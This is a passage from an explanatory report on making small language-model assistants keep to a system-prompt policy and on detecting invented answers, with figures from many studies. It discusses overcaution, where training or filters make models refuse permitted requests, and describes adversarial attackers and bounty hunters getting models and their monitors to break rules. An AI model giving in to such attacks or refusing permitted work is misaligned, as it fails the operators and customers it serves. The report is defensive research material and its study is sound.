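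Work on coding assistants also suggests that content matters, not just length. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of long programming sessions and asked the model an unrelated question at each one, such as its favourite programming language. They compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. In one session with more than 1,200 user turns, Claude's answers were less like those of a typical assistant after the real session than after the filler. The gap was present at the first snapshot and persisted through all 12, so it did not build up steadily. The study measured the model's default manner, not its adherence to a written policy, but a developer could use the same control. If the router assistant breaks more rules after a real ten-turn conversation than after ten turns of filler, the conversation's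 content is contributing to the failures, not just its length.

A single failure can have a large effect on a model's later responses. Lei and colleagues showed this with a human resources assistant by giving each model a reworded off-topic question that it had previously answered, then asking another off-topic question. The table compares how often the models refused the second question with how often they refused the same kind of question at the start of a conversation.

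| Model | Plain, at the start | Plain, after a failure | Reworded, at the start | Reworded, after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.6% | 58.7% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| Mistral 24B (not small) | 99.9% | 99.3% | 92.9% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (not small) | 97.7% | 99.1% | 74.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B (not small) | 99.9% | 80.6% | 94.9% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (not small) | 99.6% | 53.0% | 68.9% | 2.8% |

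All five models refused far fewer reworded questions after a failure. Refusals of plain questions barely changed for Mistral and Gemma but fell sharply for Phi-4 and Llama.

The failure may not cause the whole effect, because any earlier exchange might make refusals less likely. In a related experiment, Lei and colleagues asked the banking assistant ordinary in-scope questions before an off-topic one. Phi-4 refused less often as the number of in-scope questions grew, while Qwen-3's refusal rate hardly changed. A direct comparison would require asking the same assistant the same second question after a failure, after a refusal and after an ordinary answer.

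Whatever the exact cause, the company can't assume that violations in one conversation are independent. Suppose a customer asks an assistant built on Phi-4 two reworded off-topic questions in a row. At the 66.7% refusal rate, the chance that the assistant answers both would be about 11% if its responses were independent. If it refuses only 8.3% of such questions after answering the first, the chance rises to about 31%. A test that asks each question in a new conversation would miss this difference.

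## What makes a small model keep to its policy better?

When the router assistant breaks its rules, the company can change the prompt, how the software picks each token, or the model's parameters. Each option usually costs more than the one before. The company can also leave all three unchanged and check the messages that go in and out of the model.

### Restating the policy after the question

Lei and colleagues tested two remedies for off-topic answers, both of which add text to the customer's message that the customer never sees. P-ground adds an instruction after the question to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. Q-ground has the model reduce the question to its simplest form before responding. If a customer disguises a tax question as a question about routers, the reduced version should be a plain tax question, which models refuse more readily.

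Phi-4 was the only small model among the five open models tested. The table gives its results in English.

| Addition | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.14% | 83.74% | 27.75% | 70.30 |
| Q-ground | 90.76% | 97.90% | 75.10% | 88.57 |
| P-ground | 84.38% | 98.78% | 80.03% | 86.80 |

The paper reports gains of 16.65 points for Q-ground and 14.88 for P-ground. These gains are measured from a starting score of 71.92, which doesn't match the rates. Measured from 70.30, the gains are 18.3 and 16.5 points.

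Part of the gain comes from Phi-4 telling topics apart better. On plain questions, *d′* rises from 2.64 to 3.36 with Q-ground and 3.26 with P-ground. The threshold for refusing also shifts, so Phi-4 refuses more in-scope questions. On the support page imagined earlier, with 950 in-scope questions and 50 plain off-topic ones, Phi-4 would make about 54 mistakes without any addition, 89 with Q-ground and 149 with P-ground. The additions are worth using only if off-topic answers do much more harm than mistaken refusals, or if many customers disguise their off-topic requests.

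The same sentence can make another model perform much worse. P-ground cut the in-scope acceptance rate of Gemma 3 27B from 73.71% to 37.14%, and its *d′* on plain questions fell from 2.21 to 1.62. With P-ground, Mistral 24B accepted slightly more in-scope questions in English, but its acceptance rate fell from 75.43% to 30.48% in Chinese and from 66.57% to 18.57% in Hindi. By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B gained 41 points in English and lost almost no in-scope answers. A developer who adds such a sentence therefore needs to repeat the in-scope test in every language that customers use.

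### Reminders during a conversation

Reminders can also come at intervals. In the student role-play described earlier, Leins and colleagues inserted a hidden message after the 8th, 16th and 24th turns, containing either the full persona or two sentences telling the model to remember it. The full text slowed the later decline in the persona score by 35% and the short reminder by 22%. When the software instead sent the message only after the score had dropped far enough, the figures were 38% and 27%. The difference between the two schedules was not statistically significant, so a fixed schedule seems good enough.

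None of these reminders stopped the decline. Each reminder stayed in the model's input for only one reply, and its effect faded quickly. When reminders repeated the full persona on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.82 points over stretches with a reminder and fell by 5.19 over stretches without one, though the second figure includes the steep early decline before any reminder. This is a reason to try restating the rules on every turn.

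A more specific message worked much better. A separate monitor model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour early in the conversation and wrote two to four sentences on what to correct. This slowed the decline by 87%. The test somewhat favours this method, because the monitor worked from ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score. But a developer can easily copy the idea for rules that code can check. If the router assistant's last reply had 140 words, the software could add a note that it was too long. The study did not test small models, so the percentages may not carry over to them.

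Repeating the whole system prompt leaves less space for the conversation. Li and colleagues noted this drawback when they repeated the prompt before user messages on Llama 2 70B, although the method worked well late in conversations. The router company could save most of that space by repeating only its five rules, without the manual.

### Who should write the list of rules?

Asking the model to write the reminder itself can backfire. As the previous section described, Llama 3.1 8B followed fewer rules when Varshney and Yadav had it list the current and withdrawn rules before each reply. The model left out rules, confused one type with another, and invented requirements from the content of the task, and it always left the list of withdrawn rules empty. The share of error-free conversations fell from 27.5% to 8.8%, and relapse, the rate at which the model still followed withdrawn rules, rose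 from 10.9% to 16.2%.

Llama did better when a program supplied a correct list, but only if the list left out withdrawn rules. This result comes from 300 other conversations.

| List supplied to the model | Current rules followed | Withdrawn rules still followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Current rules only | 87.7% | 14.8% |
| Current rules, plus withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading | 87.1% | 38.0% |

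Naming a withdrawn rule almost tripled relapse, apparently because the mention prompted the behaviour. The experiment tested only formatting rules given by the user, so a ban in a system prompt may work differently. Still, a company that drops a rule should delete it from the prompt instead of adding a line that cancels it. The router company's rules never change during a conversation, so its software can always restate them exactly and doesn't need a list written by the model.

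### Strengthening the policy's effect on each token

The next group of methods changes the calculation that produces each token, without changing the prompt or the parameters. Developers can use these methods only if they control the serving software.

Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for every token, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. Let *p*₁(*y*) be the probability of token *y* with the system prompt and *p*₀(*y*) its probability without it. The new score is

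ln *p̂*(*y*) = ln *p*₀(*y*) + *γ* × [ln *p*₁(*y*) − ln *p*₀(*y*)]

and the software rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. At *γ* = 1 the formula gives *p*₁, the ordinary probability. Larger values strengthen the prompt's effect.

In the earlier example about a competitor's router, the policy raised the chance that a reply starts with "I" from 5% to 85% and lowered the chance of "To", which begins the reset instructions, from 70% to 10%. With *γ* = 1.5, and with all other openings treated as a single token, the chance of "I" rises to about 98% and the chance of "To" falls to about 1%.

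The exaggeration can also promote a token that is improbable even with the prompt. Mu and colleagues therefore excluded every token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. They tested the method on RealGuardrails, their benchmark based on system prompts from real assistants. It has 239 handwritten cases, in which the user's request either fits or conflicts with the system prompt, and the 504 distractor cases described in the previous section.

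With *γ* = 1.5, the pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63.3% to 78.2% on the distractor cases and from 66.6% to 75.5% on System-IFEval, the test of formatting rules in the system message. On the handwritten cases it rose only from 51.9% to 54.4%. That gain is too small to trust, since the same unmodified model scored 47.3% on those cases elsewhere in the paper. Guidance also added little to a version of Llama that the researchers had already trained to follow system prompts. Running the model twice per token roughly doubles the computation, which is a considerable burden on a phone or a laptop.

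Split-softmax increases the attention that the model pays to the system prompt. Li and colleagues designed it to counter the decline in attention described in the previous section. Each attention head gives the prompt's tokens a total share *π* of its attention. The method replaces *π* with *πᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, by rescaling the weight *αᵢ* on each token *i*:

*α′ᵢ* = *αᵢ* × *πᵏ* / *π*, if the token is in the system prompt

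*α′ᵢ* = *αᵢ* × (1 − *πᵏ*) / (1 − *π*), if it is anywhere else

The weights still add up to 1. With *k* = 0.8, a share of 20% becomes 27.6%, and a share of 5% becomes 9.1%. Smaller shares grow by a larger factor, so the correction is strongest where attention has declined most.

In the original experiments on Llama 2 70B, Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with guidance and with repeating the prompt. Every method lowered the model's accuracy on exam questions, so they compared the methods at settings that caused equal losses. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the other two did. Guidance worked very well in the first round but became less effective as the conversation went on.

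When Mu and colleagues later tried split-softmax, no setting helped much, even when they applied it only to some of the middle layers. They give no figures and no reason. The original evidence was thin, with only five system prompts combined into 20 pairs. The two tests also measured different things. Li and colleagues mostly checked whether a single instruction, such as replying in French, faded over 16 turns. In many RealGuardrails cases, one user message conflicts with one of several rules. The rules are still close to that message, and more attention to the whole system prompt doesn't help the model identify which rule applies. Conversation length can't fully explain the difference, though, because many of the distractor cases have long histories.

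Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it generates a reply. Lei and colleagues ran 15 in-scope questions through a model twice, once with the normal system prompt and once with a version that reversed the policy. They used the differences in activations to find a direction that should represent the policy, then pushed the activations along it during later replies. Scores rose by 2.6 to 17.1 points for a banking assistant and a medical scheduler on Ministral 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen-3 4B.

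These gains are the best results from a search over many layers and 13 strengths, and judging by the rates, the test probably had only about 64 off-topic questions of each kind. For Ministral, the best setting pushed the activations away from the normal policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the method. Lei and colleagues conclude that steering brings little benefit.

### Training on good and bad replies

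Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only replies to imitate. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of replies to the same input, one chosen and one rejected. It adjusts the parameters so that the chosen reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Let *r*₊ be the chosen reply's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones, and *r*₋ the same ratio for the rejected reply. Training lowers the loss

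*L* = ln(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), where *m* = *β* × (ln *r*₊ − ln *r*₋)

The setting *β* controls how far the model moves from its old behaviour. The loss starts at 0.693 because both ratios are 1. With a *β* of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626 if the chosen reply doubles in probability and the rejected one halves.

Mu and colleagues built training data for both methods from 1,850 real system prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that fit each prompt and five that conflicted with it, and GPT-4o answered them. These 18,497 examples made up about an eighth of the data for supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, the researchers used the GPT-4o replies as the chosen ones and the worst of three attempts by Mistral 7B, which broke rules more often, as the rejected ones. The table shows pass rates for two small models that Meta had already instruction-tuned.

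| Model and added training | Handwritten | Distractors | System-IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, none | 37.7% | 46.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 45.6% | 38.3% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised and DPO | 65.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 47.3% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 50.6% | 29.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised and DPO | 66.9% | 81.0% | 83.8% |

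After both training stages, the 3B model did better than the untrained 8B model on all three tests, and the 8B model beat GPT-4o mini on all five of the study's main benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B, trained from base models, also improved greatly on these three tests when DPO followed supervised training.

Supervised training alone was much less reliable. It cut the 8B model's pass rate on distractors by more than half, possibly because most of the training examples had only one turn. With DPO alone, the 8B model passed 72.0% of the handwritten cases, more than any other version of it. But that version passed only 46.9% of the cases in TensorTrust, a set of access-code games with attacks written by people, compared with 55.5% before training and 78.5% after both stages. The two methods seem to teach different things, so a developer who has the resources for both should use both.

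GPT-4o wrote the chosen replies and also judged the handwritten and distractor tests, so those results may partly reflect imitation of GPT-4o. The gain was also large on System-IFEval, which is scored by code. The best-trained 8B model still failed more than a quarter of the handwritten cases.

### Training for a single scope

Training on many system prompts should help a model follow new policies. A company with one fixed product can instead train that product's scope directly into the model. Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared ways of doing this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model had to perform certain tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, and answer every other request with "I cannot answer that."

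One of the methods, circuit breakers, works on internal representations, the numbers that a model computes for each token in each layer. For permitted requests, training penalises any movement of these numbers from their original values. For unwanted requests, it penalises any remaining similarity to them:

loss on permitted requests = ‖*h*_old − *h*_new‖²

loss on unwanted requests = max(0, cos(*h*_old, *h*_new))

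Here *h* stands for the representations before and after training. The second loss reaches zero when the new representations are at right angles to the old ones, and the model can then no longer write a sensible answer. It may produce broken text instead of a refusal, so the software has to detect this and substitute a proper message.

The table gives results for Mistral 7B when the permitted tasks were several kinds of classification and writing. The unwanted requests used in training were all mathematics and programming. "Unseen kinds" are unwanted tasks that never appeared in training.

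| Method | Permitted requests wrongly refused | Unwanted requests refused, kinds seen in training | Unwanted requests refused, unseen kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Supervised, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |

Supervised fine-tuning scores very well in the first two columns, but the fine-tuned model refused fewer unseen kinds of request than it had with the system prompt alone. It had learned to refuse only mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its scope. If the router company trained its assistant to refuse only questions about competitors' routers, the assistant might become more likely to write poems when asked.

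More varied refusal examples largely fix this. Supervised fine-tuning gave the best results when the training data included many kinds of unwanted request, and circuit breakers kept an advantage only when variety was low. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Circuit breakers were hard to tune because small changes in the number of training steps could change the results drastically. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend simpler methods when varied examples are available. Their tasks are mostly quite different from each other, so the results are weaker evidence about requests just outside a scope.

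*CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), by Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at Nvidia, extends supervised fine-tuning to whole conversations. The researchers generated dialogues on assigned topics and inserted distractor turns, in which the user tries to change the subject. Models trained on these dialogues stayed on topic better than GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral Instruct. Such data suits the router assistant because many off-topic requests will come after several legitimate ones, when some models are less likely to refuse.

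Training a model for one scope makes that scope harder to change later. If a router company starts selling security cameras, it can edit a system prompt in a minute, but it would have to retrain a model that was trained to discuss only routers.

### Training for rules that change

Varshney and Yadav also found that good examples alone were not enough. In the first stages of StateWise, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to list the current and withdrawn rules and then reply accordingly. The trained model's list was exactly right in 92% of turns on familiar types of rules, but this did not stop it from following withdrawn ones. In a test that included unfamiliar types, it followed 24.6% of withdrawn rules, up from 13.0% before training.

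They then added a short DPO stage with 931 pairs. In most pairs, the rejected reply followed a withdrawn rule and the chosen reply to the same conversation made no mistakes. The model generated all the replies, and code sorted them. After 17 minutes of training on two data-centre GPUs, relapse fell to 9.4%. The share of conversations without errors rose to 37.0%, compared with 29.0% for the original model.

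The content of the pairs affected relapse. Relapse rose to 28.4% when the rejected replies broke only rules that were still in force, but it hardly changed when the researchers swapped the labels on half of the pairs. A developer who wants to remove a particular failure should therefore include that failure among the rejected replies.

The specialised model got worse at following instructions in general. Its IFEval score fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On a benchmark where rules build up over three turns and none is withdrawn, its third-turn score fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the trained and original parameters brought the IFEval score back up to 70.6% and raised the share of error-free conversations to 41.3%, but the relapse rate rose back to 15.2%. The router company's rules stay the same throughout a conversation, so this training would probably do its product more harm than good.

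### Reinforcement learning against an attacker

OpenAI researchers took a more expensive approach in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on conflicts between messages of different rank. A typical task has a simple rule in the system message, such as never using a certain word. Training on each task goes as follows:

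1. An attacker model writes a user message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule.
2. The attacker tries the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees whether it worked and revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts.
3. GPT-5-Mini produces several replies to the final message.
4. Code checks each reply against the rule, and training makes the successful replies more probable.

The rules are deliberately easy to follow, so a failure nearly always means the model gave in to the user's message. One group of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that is not confidential according to the system message. Refusing these requests counts as a failure.

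Across 16 benchmarks, the average share of conflicts the model handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also improved on tests it had not trained on, including the handwritten RealGuardrails cases (82% to 89%). But on ordinary chat requests, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences also declined.

A second training run, without the harmless requests, shows why they matter. The model handled slightly more conflicts correctly (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who measured only resistance to conflicting instructions would have missed these losses and chosen this model.

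Guo and colleagues trained only GPT-5-Mini, which may not be a small model, since OpenAI hasn't published its size. The dataset is public, so a developer could try it on a small model. The gains may not carry over, though, because reinforcement learning needs some successful replies to reinforce. GPT-5-Mini already handled most conflicts correctly before training, whereas the small models that Geng and colleagues tested followed the system message in only about 7% to 10% of direct contradictions. A developer might need to start with supervised examples or weaker attacks.

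### Checks outside the model

All of these methods change how likely a violation is, so none can rule one out. A separate program can rule out violations of some rules, because it can block a message before the customer sees it.

The guarantee is strongest for rules that code can check completely. The router company's software could count the words and exclamation marks in each finished reply and have the model write a new one if the reply breaks either rule. If three attempts fail, it could send a fixed message that refers the customer to a person. No customer would then see an exclamation mark or a reply that is too long, whatever the model does. This would add some delay, because the software can't show the reply while the model is still writing it.

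Scope, formality and faithfulness to the manual require judgement, so the guarantee is only as good as the classifier. Suppose 4% of replies break the scope rule, and a filter catches 90% of them but also blocks 5% of good replies. Out of 1,000 replies, the filter stops 36 of the 40 violations and blocks 48 good replies. Customers see 4 violations instead of 40, but the filter blocks more good replies than bad ones.

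A filter that checks requests before they reach the model can turn away a question about tax and avoid generating a reply. Because it checks only the request, it can't detect when the model answers a legitimate question in slang or invents a password. Yunis and colleagues tested such a filter, which uses the model's internal representations of the request. In the experiment with classification and writing tasks, it stopped 91% of unseen kinds of unwanted request, more than any of the training methods, but it also refused 19% of permitted ones. It worked less well on smaller models.

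A filter placed after the model can check the reply the customer would receive, but it misses violations when it has the same weaknesses as the model, which is especially likely if it is a copy. Guo and colleagues used their trained model as its own monitor and offered 127 people cash bounties to defeat the system. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against the trained model and 7.1% against the trained model with the monitor. Adding the monitor therefore reduced the trained model's failure rate by about two fifths. The attackers made dozens of attempts per task, far more than an ordinary customer would.

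Having a model rewrite its reply is riskier than blocking the reply. When Mu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B correct its own replies, its pass rate rose from 61.9% to 69.8% on distractors but fell by about 4 points on TensorTrust and on a benchmark of games and security rules. A corrected reply can break a rule that the original followed, so the software has to check the corrected reply too.

Repeated attempts don't remove the need for the fixed message either, because some questions may fail every time. If 5% of replies were too long and each attempt were independent, three failures in a row would happen about once in 8,000 questions. But the factory reset takes fifteen steps, and a complete answer might exceed 120 words on every attempt. The filter would then enforce the limit by giving a referral to every customer who asked for the full procedure.

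## How are invented answers detected?

Suppose a customer asks the router assistant for the default password, and the assistant makes one up. If the company has supplied a manual, a checker can compare the reply with it and find that the password isn't there. Without a manual, the checker has to know the real password or look for signs that the model was guessing.

A hallucination can therefore contradict a supplied source, add to it, or, when there is no source, be false about the world. The fourth router rule is to state only what is in the manual, so a reply that contradicts the manual or adds to it violates the policy. Checking that rule requires only the reply and the manual, not other knowledge of routers.

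Supplying the manual doesn't guarantee that a small model will use it. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters passages that always contained the answer. In an analysis of 2,588 failures, replies that ignored the passage completely accounted for 61% to 100% of failures. The passages also caused the models to miss at least 42% of the questions they had answered correctly without them.

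### Comparing each claim with the source

A grounding check tests whether the source supports a reply. A typical one has four steps:

1. Split the reply into claims, short statements that can each be right or wrong on their own.
2. Find the passages of the source that are most relevant to each claim.
3. Give each claim and its passages to an entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.
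4. Combine the results into a decision about the whole reply.

*CLATTER* (2025) labels each claim by whether the source supports it, refutes it, or contains no evidence either way. Suppose the router manual says to hold the reset button for ten seconds, after which the status light turns amber. The assistant tells a customer to hold the button for ten seconds until the light turns green, then log in with the password "router123".

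| Claim in the reply | What the manual says | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the reset button for ten seconds. | The same | Supported |
| The status light turns green. | It turns amber. | Refuted |
| The password is "router123". | Nothing | No evidence |

The split matters because the first two claims come from one sentence, and a classifier that judged the whole sentence might accept it even though only half of it is right.

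The router company also has to decide how many bad claims a reply may contain. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a method that flags a reply if at least one claim is confidently contradicted. The company should also flag claims without evidence, such as the invented password, because the fourth rule forbids them.

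Some checkers skip the splitting. *LettuceDetect* (2025) reads the source, the question and the reply together and estimates the probability that each token of the reply is unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens that score above 50% into a highlighted passage, so a reviewer could see "green" and "router123" marked. Its input limit is 4,096 tokens, so a company with a long manual would have to select the relevant pages first.

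Grounding checkers can be small enough to run beside a small model. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a checker with 1 billion parameters to write out its reasoning before giving a result. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have checked against documents, the checker reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for MiniCheck, a widely used checker with 7 billion parameters, and 75.9% for GPT-4o.

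Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%. The average can hide an important difference, as *GauntletScore* (2026) warns. A checker that accepts 96% of supported claims and catches 60% of unsupported ones scores 78%, and so does one with the two rates reversed. The first would let two in five invented claims through to customers, and the second would flag two in five correct ones. (The next section covers what such false alarms do when violations are rare, and how to correct a measured rate for a detector's errors.)

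### When the subject or the source changes

A good benchmark score may not carry over to router manuals. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the 7B MiniCheck scored 50.0%, no better than accepting everything, and the 1B checker from *ThinknCheck* scored 64.7%. *FISCAL* (2025) tested the same MiniCheck model on three sets of financial claims, and its ordinary accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 71.7%. Further training on synthetic financial examples added only 4 points on one of the two outside datasets and 6 on the other.

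*PremiseCheck* (2026) tested MiniCheck on comments from peer reviews of research papers. MiniCheck's AUROC was 59.5%, meaning it had a 59.5% chance of giving a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing gives 50%. The reference system scored only 3.7 points higher than MiniCheck, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the task itself. Before relying on a checker, a router company should have people label a sample of its own assistant's claims and test the checker on them.

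A grounding check also can't detect an error in the source. If the manual misprints the reset time, the checker will accept a reply that repeats the misprint and reject one that gives the correct time, so someone has to test the manual against the product.

### Asking the same question several times

When there is no source to check against, a checker can ask the model the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. They tend to agree when the model has learned the fact and vary when it is guessing. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea by looking for contradictions between a reply and other replies to the same question. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it as a hallucination detector in 2024.

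Semantic entropy expresses the disagreement as one number. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the calculation:

1. Draw *K* answers to the question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, so that "ten seconds" and "10 s" count as one answer.
3. Divide the size of each cluster by *K* to get its share *pₖ*.
4. Calculate *H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ* over all the clusters.

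Suppose an assistant without a manual answers ten times how long to hold the reset button. Six answers say ten seconds, three say thirty and one says five. Then

*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90

The entropy is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all had different meanings. The company could set a threshold of, say, 0.5 and refer the customer to a person whenever the entropy exceeds it. But the entropy doesn't show which answer is right, and the six answers that agree may all be wrong.

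Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, which is a lot for a product that runs on a laptop. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) introduced a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needed 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, or about six instead of ten.

### Errors that never vary

The main weakness of sampling is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The entropy is then zero, as it would be if the model gave the same correct answer every time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, which are only a subset of hallucinations.

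Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using four small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they classed the error as self-consistent. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 82% to 92% on errors that varied and 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones.

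This contrast is partly due to the definition, because the researchers sorted errors by how much the answers agreed, and semantic entropy measures the same agreement. The results for other detectors are more informative, because every other type they tried also did worse on self-consistent errors, including those that don't use sampling. They also found that larger models make fewer errors that vary between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Sampling may therefore catch a larger share of errors on a small model than on a large one.

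The number of errors that look self-consistent depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations with low semantic entropy in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, so some of their self-consistent errors might have varied at a higher temperature.

Comparing answers from two model families can help detect invented answers, because models rarely share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated Qwen 2.5 14B's wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. This check requires running a second model.

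Sampling can also miss policy violations by the router assistant. If the model knows how to reset a competitor's router, it will give the same correct instructions every time, so the entropy will be zero even though the reply breaks both the scope rule and the rule to state only what is in the manual.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether the text the model is generating is false. It adds very little computation, and the model doesn't have to generate any more answers. The probe needs access to those activations, which a company has if it runs an open model on its own machines.

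Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had a model write long answers, and Claude searched the web to label each name or date in them as supported or not. They then recorded the activations at each token and fitted a probe of this form:

*pᵢ* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *hᵢ* + *b*))

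*hᵢ* is the list of activations at token *i* in one layer near the end of the model, and *w* and *b* are the weights and constant learned in training. *pᵢ* is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented item. If *w* · *hᵢ* + *b* is 2, this probability is 88%, and if it is −2, 12%. The software can compute *pᵢ* for every token as the model writes, so it could stop a reply before the customer sees an invented password.

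The probe reached an AUROC of 87% on Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a small model, compared with 71% for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. The probe learned from imperfect labels. When errors were planted in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Obeso and colleagues also found that labelled answers from one model can train probes for another, and they released the data, so a developer of a small model doesn't need to repeat the labelling.

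These probes target factual errors, so they may miss a statement that is true but absent from the manual, which the fourth rule also forbids. Training probes to detect departures from a source instead has had uneven results. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), probes on Gemma 2 9B found unsupported passages in news summaries with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of flagged passages that are unsupported with the share of unsupported passages that the probe flags. On artificial stories with planted contradictions, the best score for the same model was 0.70.

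Some studies of small models report high detection scores. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached an average AUROC of 95.2% with simple probes on three models with about 7 billion parameters. They used a controlled design with paired examples and limit their claims to it. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports 90.4% to 92.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, for models stored at reduced precision. Those figures come from whichever layer worked best.

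### Detectors on small models' own replies

Detectors score lower on replies that small models wrote themselves. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on the same set of replies from four small models. The table gives the AUROC of six of the detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which models write from supplied documents.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
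| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the model states | 60.1% | 61.2% | 63.5% | 67.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, with an entailment classifier | 60.6% | 71.3% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 60.3% | 51.3% | 61.2% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model's own tokens were) | 62.1% | 70.8% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled replies | 70.3% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 76.4% |
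| MIND, a probe trained without labels | 62.9% | 65.2% | 79.2% | 83.7% |

A probe did best on every model. MIND beat SAPLMA only on the Qwen models. Perplexity, which needs a single pass and no training, did at least as well as semantic entropy on every model and nearly matched or beat SelfCheckGPT. Asking the model for its confidence took little compute but was not much better than guessing.

Semantic entropy did much worse here than on the short questions of Tan and colleagues. One likely reason is that the replies here are long. Two long replies rarely have exactly the same meaning, so the five samples may often have formed five clusters. When they do, the entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61, whether the replies are right or wrong.

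GPT-4o mini labelled which replies were hallucinations, so the scores partly measure agreement with its labels. The comparison also left out grounding checkers like MiniCheck, even though RAGTruth supplies the documents they need.

The probes' lead may come partly from the make-up of the RAGTruth dataset. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) showed that it mixes three tasks with very different hallucination rates. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of replies that turned structured data into text, 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text reply had an AUROC of 71%, almost as high as a leading detector's 73%. On the question-answering task alone, that detector's AUROC was only 64%.

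Dubanowska and colleagues then took a simple probe that had reached about 80% on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, another set of questions about documents. Its score fell to 51%, practically the same as guessing. But when Tan and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse, the AUROC stayed at about 90% on errors that varied, although those two datasets share the same short question-and-answer format. A router company that wanted a probe would have to train and test it on labelled replies from its own assistant.

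### Questions that have no answer

The three methods above can check replies while the product runs. Before release, a developer can also ask questions that the source can't answer and count how often the model replies that it can't answer. Any specific answer to such a question must be invented, so scoring doesn't depend on a detector to judge what is true.

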